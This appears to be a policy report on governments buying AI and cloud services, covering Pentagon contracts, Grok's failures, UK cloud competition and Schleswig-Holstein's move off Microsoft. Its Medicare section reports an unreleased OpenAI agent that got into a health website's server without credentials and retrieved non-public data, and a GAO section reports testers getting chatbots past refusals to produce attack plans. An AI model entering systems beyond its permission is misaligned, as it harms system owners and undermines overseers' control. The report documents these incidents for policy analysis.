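| Surveillance of Americans | Contract bans mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic, reportedly | The government, in Tillipman's reading |
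| Enforcement during use | None, because Anthropic cannot see or change installed models | Safety filters that OpenAI says it controls and updates |

OpenAI added the wording on surveillance on March 2, after a public backlash that included a user boycott. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the company's services. Public criticism led to better terms for OpenAI in three days, which suggests that the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits as long as it could still interpret them.

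Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the wording. If the ban applies only to "intentional" surveillance, it may not cover information about Americans that the system turns up while doing something else. And because the limits depend on existing law and policy, the government decides what they mean at the time. A vendor that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only afterwards, possibly months or years later. The 2025 awards were also reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules, so a vendor has only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

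OpenAI's main protection is technical. It says that its models run only in the cloud, where it can operate and update filters that block forbidden uses, and that its security-cleared staff are involved. If so, OpenAI can intervene while its model is in use, which Anthropic could not do. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a vendor disabling the system during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with the filters, which give OpenAI more practical power to block a request than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about a vendor's right to refuse a use than its technical ability to block one.

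The filters might not survive a serious disagreement for long. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and Tillipman reads this as covering filters as well as contract terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the filters "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

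By Altman's account, OpenAI's safety conditions depend on the quality of its models, just as Anthropic's did. OpenAI can keep its filters while its models are clearly better than xAI's, but the Pentagon can demand that it remove them once a less restrictive rival catches up. The seven agreements on classified networks make the Pentagon less dependent on any single vendor and weaken each vendor's ability to insist on safety terms.

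The Intercept obtained an OpenAI contract amendment dated February 27 with a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out the whole section. The outlet found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, though the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon asked OpenAI in two documents to minimize how often its model refused military requests. Both sides said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

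OpenAI's February amendment also provides for company engineers to work in military commands. They could notice misuse that a distant vendor would miss, but they would also help build the systems that make OpenAI hard to replace, as Anthropic's engineers did for Anthropic.

Anthropic's bans might have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. A written ban can deter officials who expect investigators or courts to read the contract later, but it does little to reveal violations if the vendor cannot see how the buyer uses the product and the buyer does not have to report that use.

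As a safeguard, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model on realistic prompts before approving it. Those tests can show whether a model works, but not whether the military should use it to watch Americans. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should answer that kind of question. A statute would bind the government whichever vendor it chose, whereas Anthropic's limits stopped applying as soon as the Pentagon could use another company's model. GSA has also proposed an "any lawful" purpose rule for civilian contracts, which would give vendors less freedom to set their own limits.

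## What governments did after AI vendors' failures: Grok in the United States and OpenAI in Australia

The Pentagon tried to expel Anthropic over a contract term, although many Pentagon staff relied on Claude. A safety failure seems a better reason to drop a vendor, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both had public ones while they were selling to governments. Their customers depended on them less than Microsoft's did when Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023. If governments forgive vendors mainly because leaving is expensive, the United States should have found it easy to drop xAI, and Australia to drop OpenAI.

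### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized on July 12. It blamed a software change that for 16 hours had let extremist posts by X users influence Grok's replies.

Officials could read Grok's posts when everyone else did. Within a week, the Pentagon named xAI as one of four companies that would develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The agreement set only a maximum for spending, so the Pentagon could have kept the agreement and spent little.

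GSA seems to have reacted more strongly at first. Wired reported in August 2025 that GSA had been preparing a deal with xAI and dropped the company after the Hitler posts. Later that month, Wired reported that Josh Gruenbaum, GSA's purchasing chief, had told staff by email to make Grok available again "ASAP" on the White House's instructions. GSA announced the 42-cent offer in September.

Lock-in can't explain the Pentagon's decision or GSA's reversal, because hardly any federal office depended on Grok in the summer of 2025. If Wired's account of the email is right, politics better explains GSA's reversal. The reversal probably wasn't simple favoritism, since Musk and President Trump had fallen out publicly in June.

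Officials also had reasonable grounds for keeping xAI. A fourth chatbot gave agencies another alternative when they negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI also said the fault lay in code around the model, not the model itself. If so, a government version without that code would not have behaved the same way. This is only a partial defense, because the episode also showed how little xAI had checked a change before releasing it.

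### Sexualized images, early 2026

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexual poses or very little clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations.

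On January 12, in the middle of the scandal, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil. Advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to stop agencies from using Grok. But by May, xAI's new owner, SpaceX, was one of the suppliers cleared for classified networks. Civilian agencies could still order Grok for 42 cents in the fall.

The government could leave xAI without proving a breach of contract, because federal contracts for commercial products normally let an agency end them for its own convenience. An agency that had paid 42 cents would lose almost nothing by doing so. An executive order of July 2025 had also told agencies to require truthful and ideologically neutral language models in their contracts, and to charge the vendor for removing a model that failed to comply. This would shift part of the switching cost onto the vendor. The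 budget office didn't issue guidance for the order until December, after GSA's deal with xAI, so it is unclear whether the deal contained such a term.

Less than seven weeks after Hegseth welcomed Grok, he ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon was evidently more willing to forgive a vendor for harmful output from its consumer product than for refusing to allow certain military uses. One can defend that ranking because the images harmed people outside the military and punishing xAI was the job of other authorities. But a vendor that watched both episodes would have learned that accepting the Pentagon's terms mattered more than having a good safety record.

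The scandals' effect on federal employees' use of Grok is less clear. Being on GSA's list means only that agencies may order a product, and some offices may have avoided Grok without saying so.

### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare website

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing, without the usual safeguards of its public products, an unreleased AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI had asked it a question about medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

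The agent found that it could run commands on the website's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the Medicare website | June 19 | 0 |
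| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff notice the email | September 11 | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | About September 19 | 92 |

Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after news that its agents had hacked the US technology company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information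 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

For the first 54 days, as far as the documents show, neither OpenAI's security team nor the Australian government noticed anything. Much of the criticism has concerned the four weeks between August 12 and September 10. Australia already requires companies to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline from the day its security team documented the breach, the government would have heard by August 15, still eight weeks late. Only better monitoring of the agent or the website could have removed most of the delay.

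The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. The prime minister's office found out nine days later.

### What Australia did about it

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, called it unacceptable and complained directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman. The government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. On November 10 it released 18 recommendations from the review, accepted all of them, and announced plans for an AI safety regulator.

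Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) summarizes the main proposals, which would apply to AI companies generally. The government is considering duties to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" and that the country's AI Safety Institute would test models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

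The duty to maintain security throughout development fits this case best. An agency's contract for ChatGPT would normally cover the product the agency buys, but the agent that entered the Medicare website was an internal test system that no agency had bought. A law could cover both purchased products and internal test systems.

How much the package will bind companies is still uncertain. The recommendation on mandatory reporting is only to "consider" it, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough." His criticism is somewhat more credible because his university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

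OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. It isn't clear that the company broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), probably in part because OpenAI says nobody meant the agent to break in. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offense that would avoid the problem of proving intent. A company would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to judge what counted as reasonable steps for a company testing an agent whose behavior it couldn't fully predict.

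The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, so punishing the company severely might also have discouraged others from disclosing breaches. The review therefore recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. A duty to report also encourages disclosure, as long as the penalty for hiding an incident is worse than the consequences of admitting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

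Part of the government's response concerned its own weaknesses. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government would retire vulnerable computer systems sooner. Outsiders can't judge how much the review blamed these systems, because the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Services Australia, which had run the vulnerable website and overlooked the first email, helped conduct the review.

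### Did OpenAI lose government business?

OpenAI had very little Australian government business to lose. By October 2025 it had won two one-year contracts, worth A$50,000 from the Treasury and A$25,000 from the Commonwealth Grants Commission, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). It was the only company invited to bid for either. Under the original terms, the Treasury contract would have ended around the time of the breach, and the Commission contract soon after the breach became public.

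No agency appears to have announced that it was suspending or ending its use of OpenAI's products. The contracts were so small that canceling them would have been mostly symbolic. They were also unrelated to the Medicare website, so they probably did not give the government a claim over the breach.

Spending understates OpenAI's place in government. In October 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommended that agencies encourage staff to use public AI tools such as ChatGPT with routine official data. Staff can do this without a government contract, so ending OpenAI's contracts would not have ended their use of ChatGPT.

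Australia's larger interest in OpenAI was investment. In December 2025 the government welcomed a plan by OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC for a A$7 billion data center in Sydney, in a joint statement by Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*. Jason Kwon, who later apologized to parliament, had earlier sought a meeting to discuss AI projects and "strategic investment opportunities", according to a Department of Finance briefing for the finance minister, Katy Gallagher. A government that wants such investment has a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to the cost of replacing a chatbot.

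The investment gave Australia leverage as well. When Albanese revealed the breach, the data center still needed approval from the state of New South Wales, where an OpenAI agent had also accessed a crime research database. OpenAI probably cared much more about that approval than about A$75,000 in contracts. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) quoted experts who thought planners might now ask more of AI companies.

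Politics is a poor explanation for a mild response in Australia, where the government proposed new laws despite American objections. Relations with Washington may also have restrained the government, since the Trump administration already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its charges on platforms that carry news. But Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government had decided that voters' worries about AI favored action. An August poll had found that 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity.

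The small harm is a better explanation. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", because no personal details seem to have leaked. A breach that exposed patients' records might have led to a prosecution or a ban on OpenAI's products.

### OpenAI's position in Washington

OpenAI had far more federal customers in the United States. On August 4, 2026, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use its GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise. One of those models had helped carry out an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. ChatGPT Enterprise's security approval concerns government data, so a model's attack on someone else's computers would not necessarily affect that approval.

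GSA announced OpenAI's new prices through 2028 on September 10, within a day of the email to Services Australia. The timing isn't evidence about GSA's judgment, because Albanese didn't reveal the breach until about two weeks later. The prices took effect on October 1 as planned. GSA could have delayed them to ask for incident reporting, but the victim was a foreign government, and any delay would have left agencies without a successor to the one-dollar deal.

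Weak contract terms may have made it harder for agencies to ask vendors for more. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported in April that officials buying AI had trouble with contract terms and with testing systems continuously after purchase. An agency whose contract doesn't require notice of incidents can't claim a breach when the vendor gives none. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on October 1 that GSA had issued new AI terms it could use immediately in new contracts. That was a year after the first one-dollar orders and the deal with xAI.

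### A test that every vendor failed

An agency that dropped OpenAI or xAI would probably have moved to one of their main competitors. In spring 2026, GAO tested whether those competitors were any safer against one kind of misuse. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning attacks.

GAO picked the four most popular AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, based on usage statistics. After consulting experts, it wrote two attack scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO then checked the platforms' answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

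All four platforms gave harmful assistance that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques. The companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

GAO's result weakens a buyer's threat to leave, because every rival failed too. Section 1's arithmetic can be extended to show this. Let f be what the current vendor's safety failures cost the agency each year, and g what a rival's failures would cost. The agency does better to stay as long as

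p + f ≤ r + g + S/T.

If failures cost the agency the same with either vendor (f = g), safety gives it no reason to leave, even when switching is free. Suppose failures cost the hypothetical agency $500,000 a year with either vendor. It can complain, but its vendor knows that moving wouldn't help. If the rival cut its failure costs to $100,000 a year, moving would save $1.2 million over three years. That would justify replacing a chatbot if switching cost $100,000, but not a system that cost $3 million to switch.

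GAO's test can't show that f and g are equal. GAO recorded whether each platform eventually gave feasible help, not how much effort that took, and it tested two platforms on a different scenario from the other two. One platform may have been much harder to misuse than another. GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results, so a buyer couldn't favor the better ones even if the details revealed a difference. The test also had no comparison group of people planning without AI, so it doesn't show how much the platforms added to what someone could find elsewhere.

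An agency may have little reason to act on such differences anyway. GAO tested what a malicious member of the public could do, whereas an agency mostly worries about its own employees and data. If it chose a safer vendor, most of the benefit would go to people outside the agency, while the agency itself would pay the higher price or use the poorer product. GSA, which buys for the whole government, is better placed to consider the public's interest.

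Anthropic has had agent failures too. Its agents hacked other organizations, though it told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. The vendors may differ in how quickly they disclose such failures. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Buyers could compare notification deadlines across bids and write them into contracts.

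When every supplier fails, a buyer can still demand the same improvement from all of them. GSA could require vendors to pass a repeat of GAO's test to take part in the next round of government-wide deals, and give them enough notice to prepare. The first company to pass would give agencies the better alternative they now lack. Until one did, the threat would be believable only if GSA were willing to buy less AI or postpone renewals. Australia's proposed standards would rely less on such threats, because they would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, whether or not the government buys from it.

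## Britain's agreements with large suppliers and Schleswig-Holstein's move off Microsoft

Australia plans to regulate AI companies by law, but a government that wants better terms as a customer has to be able to buy elsewhere. Britain has mostly sought discounts from its existing cloud suppliers, and in 2025 it also signed memoranda with leading AI companies. Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has been replacing Microsoft's office software for about 30,000 employees and has published enough figures to roughly estimate the cost of switching.

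### Discounts for the whole British government

Britain's central purchasing body, the Crown Commercial Service, negotiated with AWS and Microsoft on behalf of the whole public sector. AWS signed its One Government Value Agreement in 2020 and renewed it in 2023. Microsoft's first such agreement dates from 2018, and its latest began in November 2024 and runs for five years. Each agreement sets prices and discounts, and departments sign their own contracts under it. Like GSA's OneGov deals, the agreements let small public bodies buy at prices they could not have negotiated alone.

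Discounts of this kind can also discourage a department from trying a rival, especially if they depend on how much it spends. Suppose a department uses £10 million of cloud services a year at list price and gets 15 percent off for committing to that amount, so it pays £8.5 million. If it moves a fifth of the work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full £8 million for the rest. The move saves money only if the rival charges less than £500,000 for work that would cost £2 million at list price. Moving one system is usually the cheapest way to test a rival, but this discount penalizes it more heavily than leaving completely. A discount that shrinks gradually as spending falls would do less harm.

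The Cabinet Office's digital unit warned in a 2024 internal paper that concentration and lock-in were weakening the government's bargaining power with cloud vendors. The competition authority was already examining the same suppliers.

### What the competition authority found

Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the cloud market for a year and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. One of Ofcom's concerns was the egress fee, which a cloud provider charges for moving data to a competitor, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*.

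In its decision of July 31, 2025, the CMA's inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider in a year. A low switching rate can also mean that customers are satisfied, as with Greenstein's mainframe buyers, so the inquiry's evidence on obstacles to switching matters more. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* lists three obstacles: egress fees, poor compatibility between clouds, and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its business software for use on other companies' clouds. ITPro's *Misses the mark* reports the CMA's argument that the licensing terms encourage customers to run Windows Server on Azure, as well as objections from Microsoft and AWS. American officials had told GAO about similar fees. The inquiry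 group did not find that discounts for committed spending were harming competition.

At the provisional stage, the CMA estimated that customers could save more than £400 million a year if competition worked better, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The estimate covers private companies as well as government.

Egress fees got much of the attention, but they are probably a small part of the cost of leaving. At an invented price of 5 pence a gigabyte, a department with 500 terabytes would pay £25,000 to move it all out, far less than the cost of the engineering work in a case like the Navy's. The fee matters more to a department that uses two clouds. If its systems exchange 50 terabytes a month, it would pay £30,000 a year at the same price.

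### Voluntary changes, then a case against Microsoft

In the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. A company with that status must follow conduct rules that the CMA writes for it, which could include rules to make switching easier.

On March 31, 2026, the CMA's board chose not to open those investigations and instead accepted voluntary changes by the two companies. Microsoft had already dropped egress fees for customers leaving its cloud, and it extended the exemption to transfers over its own global network from British data centers. According to The Stack, AWS made transfers free for British customers who move individual services while keeping others with AWS, which makes a partial move cheaper. The law firm Macfarlanes reported that the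 board cited market developments since the inquiry, including changes the companies had made.

Kirkwood (2026) pointed out in Tech Policy Press that the commitments are not binding and that smaller providers consider public procurement itself a barrier. Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* lists the government's instruction to favor growth among the factors behind the decision. Australia's government had a similar reason to be lenient with OpenAI, which was planning to invest there. But the voluntary approach was quick, and the CMA kept the option of a formal investigation.

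On May 14 the CMA opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software, where the company's position is older and probably stronger. Adshead (2026) reported in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that 25 organizations had backed designating Microsoft by June. One respondent, the Open Cloud Coalition, estimated the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. Google belongs to the coalition and competes with Microsoft, so the estimate needs independent checking.

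On October 16 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. It has until February 13, 2027, to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would not change any contract by itself, because the CMA would still have to write rules. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* lists bundling and the integration of other developers' products as possible subjects for those rules.

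The same day, the CMA reviewed the cloud companies' voluntary changes and concluded that the companies could do more. On November 19, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it asked cloud developers for evidence about identity and access management, the software that controls who may use a system, and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running containers like those the Navy promised to use. Both relate more closely than egress fees do to the engineering work that makes moving expensive.

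### The memoranda with AI companies

While the CMA was examining the cloud suppliers, the technology ministry signed agreements with AI companies. Unlike the cloud agreements, these set no prices.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 (Google Cloud) and December 2025 (Google DeepMind) |
| Main subjects | Better access to public information and services | Uses in areas such as justice, defense and education, and possible investment in data centers | Replacing old systems and training up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030 (July), and scientific research (December) |
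| Safety cooperation | Continued work with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks | Sharing technical information with the institute | Joint research with the institute, including on monitoring a model's reasoning (December) |
| Later government work | Pilot of an assistant for the GOV.UK website, announced January 2026 | ChatGPT for 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff, announced October 2025 | £400 million Ministry of Defence cloud contract, announced September 2025 |

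Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and not legally binding, and they do not commit the government to buying anything. Most of their verbs are noncommittal, such as "explore". A department that wants to buy Claude or ChatGPT still needs a contract and a budget.

Government work followed in all three cases, but the memoranda may not have caused it. The Ministry of Defence is unlikely to have negotiated a £400 million contract from scratch in the two months after Google's July agreement. Anthropic's pilot is the work that most closely matches a memorandum, which had named access to public services as a goal. Even there, officials may have signed the memorandum because they already wanted to hire the company.

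A memorandum can still help a company by giving it regular access to officials before they have decided what to buy. Holding a real competition when they buy guards against this. Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside the government's own developers on the GOV.UK assistant so that the government could maintain it without the company. If the developers learn enough to take over, this will be the opposite of what Microsoft's consultants did in 2021.

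The safety cooperation is the most unusual part. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, before any of the memoranda existed and without being a large customer of either company. The companies get expert testing in return. The arrangement gives Britain some influence over safety that does not depend on its ability to switch chatbots, which would help little when every rival has similar weaknesses, as in GAO's test. However, it depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that stopped sharing models or information would break no contract, and neither memorandum sets a deadline for reporting an incident like the one in Australia.

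### Schleswig-Holstein leaves

In April 2024 Schleswig-Holstein's cabinet made LibreOffice, the free, open-source office package, the standard for the state administration. Anyone can inspect, change and run open-source software, so several companies can offer to support the same product. The state also planned to replace Microsoft's email, file sharing, user directory and eventually Windows. Schrödter (2024), the minister in charge, tied the office change to the end of Microsoft's support for Office 2016 in autumn 2025. Some of the disruption would have come even if the state had stayed with Microsoft, as with mainframes that had no compatible successor.

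The email move began in April 2025 and ended on October 2, two days later than planned. It covered more than 40,000 mailboxes, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*, an AI-assisted summary of state announcements. In a letter to parliament, Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), Schrödter explained that the state had chosen to copy every old calendar entry so that employees would not have to sort through them. By mid-September it had moved 9 million entries, many with documents attached, and expected almost 14 million. The new database could not handle the volume, and scheduling a meeting became unacceptably slow at times. Technicians reorganized the database over several evenings, and the state postponed moving some offices, including the police.

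Schrödter wrote that email kept working during this maintenance. According to heise online's *Open source migration*, judges complained that they sometimes could not reach their messages, which can include urgent requests for arrests and searches. The police union described "chaos" at the interior ministry. Schrödter apologized to employees. The state's data protection commissioner, Marit Hansen, supported reducing dependence on Microsoft but advised going more slowly and working with other states.

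By December 2025 almost 80 percent of Schleswig-Holstein's workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, replied that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work with it properly, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialized applications depended on them, and those workplaces will probably be the most expensive to move. The tax administration is following a separate timetable that the states' finance ministers agreed on.

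Employees have also lost software functions. The state removed OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, along with Office 2016 and replaced OneNote with an open-source tool. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Drucksache 20/3831* records a parliamentary question about whether the government had first asked offices which functions they could not do without. The government answered that it had asked all ministries whether and how they used OneNote.

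A year after the email move, 49 percent of state employees rated the switch positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That is short of a majority but respectable after a difficult start. The move off Windows has barely begun. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the State Chancellery, the premier's office, had moved just over 200 employees to Linux, an open-source operating system.

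### How long the switch takes to pay for itself

The state expects to save more than €15 million a year in license fees. It planned one-off spending of €9 million in 2026 on converting workplaces and improving the new software. The time the switch takes to pay for itself is the one-off cost divided by the yearly saving:

9 ÷ 15 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

This matches the ministry's claim that the money comes back in less than a year. By the switching-cost formula, even an official planning only one year ahead should have left Microsoft. Few governments have, which suggests that officials elsewhere overestimate the cost of leaving or that the €9 million is only part of that cost.

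The €9 million is certainly only part of the cost of Schleswig-Holstein's move, because it leaves out what the state spent in 2024 and 2025, when it did most of the office and email work. Every €15 million of earlier spending would add a year to the payback period. The state also has to pay for running and supporting the new software, and its employees lost working time learning it and waiting for it.

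Lost time could easily be the largest cost. If an hour of work costs €50, one lost eight-hour day for each of 30,000 employees costs €12 million, more than the whole one-off budget of €9 million for 2026. The table adds the two together. Its last column assumes that the new software costs €5 million a year more to run than the old, which cuts the annual saving to €10 million. The hourly cost, lost days and extra running cost are invented.

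| Working time lost per employee | One-off cost | Payback if €15 million saved a year | Payback if €10 million saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €9 million | 7 months | 11 months |
| One day | €21 million | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Five days | €69 million | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

Even on the worst of these assumptions, the switch pays for itself within seven years, a reasonable period for office software that a government may use for decades. But a minister facing an election in five years might be out of office before then.

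The saving is also uncertain. The ministry's December figure of €15 million was for 2026, but *Open Source* (Schrödter, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in Bern, dates it to 2025. The slides add that the state reinvests the money in open-source software and local expertise, so the budget does not necessarily fall. The number of computers is unclear too. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives it as 60,000, twice the number of employees in the original plan, perhaps because it includes more public bodies.

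A government can also reverse a switch, but it then pays for moving twice. Munich spent years moving its city administration to Linux and open-source software, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows by 2020, partly because employees were dissatisfied. In September 2025, Schleswig-Holstein's parliament debated the problems with the state's switch. The opposition Free Democrats proposed a motion holding the government responsible, but the governing coalition rejected it and passed a motion of its own. The project has survived because a minister and a parliamentary majority were willing to defend it through several months of problems.

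### What carries over to AI

Much of the work in Schleswig-Holstein came from accumulated material, such as old calendars, documents and specialized programs that depended on Word or Excel. An agency that uses a language model through a programming interface stores little of this material in the model, because the agency's own software sends text and gets text back, and the documents can stay where they were. Switching models may mean changing a few lines of code, though the agency also has to rewrite instructions, test the answers again and approve the new service.

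An example from Schleswig-Holstein is LLMoin, an AI assistant for drafting and summarizing developed by Dataport, a public IT provider owned by several German states. LLMoin used to run on OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Hinweise zur Nachnutzung von LLMoin*, guidance from the IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates government IT in Germany. In April 2026 the state began a pilot for 1,000 employees with GPT-OSS-120B in place of GPT-4.1. OpenAI made the new model too, but it published the weights, so anyone can run it. The model started on the servers of IONOS, a German company, and Dataport planned to move it to its own data center that summer.

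The state could change the model without replacing the assistant because Dataport controlled the application between the model and its users. Employees had no new program to learn. Agencies that give their staff ChatGPT or Claude directly don't have that layer, so changing the model also means changing the product that employees are used to and keep their projects in.

Running an open-weight model makes Dataport and the state responsible for safety. OpenAI can't withdraw the model, alter it without notice or forbid a lawful use in the middle of a project. But it also can't see misuse or repair a flaw on the state's servers, and no service contract requires it to report problems.

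Schrödter claims in his slides that only open source, not contracts or regulation, can end dependence on proprietary software. The British experience suggests this is too strong, since pressure from the CMA did remove some charges for leaving. Open source also leaves the state dependent on Dataport, although another operator could take over the same software.

Some AI products will be as hard to leave as office software because they are part of it. An assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and draws on the files and messages stored there. An agency that wanted a different assistant with the same access would need Microsoft's cooperation or a move off Microsoft like Schleswig-Holstein's. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA is looking at how Microsoft bundles its software and at the position of Copilot's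 rivals. If the CMA requires Microsoft to give those rivals equal access, British departments could change assistants without first changing their email.

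## Contract rules and shared platforms meant to keep switching possible

Schleswig-Holstein could replace the model behind its AI assistant because a public company, Dataport, controlled the software between the model and its users. US agencies that give their staff direct access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have no such layer. The federal government has tried to keep switching affordable for them with a purchasing policy, a standard contract clause, and a platform that offers several companies' models.

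### The budget office's 2025 memorandum

In its April 2025 memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wanted agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" when buying AI. Agencies must, where applicable, include contract terms that keep the cost of changing vendors from becoming prohibitive. OMB's examples include portable data and models, rights to code that the vendor writes under the contract, and clear licenses and prices. These terms make it cheaper to move data and spare an agency from paying twice for the same software.

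OMB also made agencies responsible for their own tests. When an agency independently evaluates an AI system, it must use data it chose and the vendor can't see, and the vendor must give it enough access and time. OMB presents this as quality control, but it also makes switching easier, because the agency can run the same tests on a rival's model.

Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent. This protects confidentiality and stops an incumbent from improving its product with data that rival bidders don't have.

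The memorandum does little about security approval or retraining. An agency must still issue an authorization to operate before it uses a new AI system.

The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid, renew or extend from September 30, 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their chatbots for a dollar or less in August 2025. Agencies that ordered in the first weeks could therefore probably do so without the new protections, and the rules would apply to them only at renewal, when their employees already used the products.

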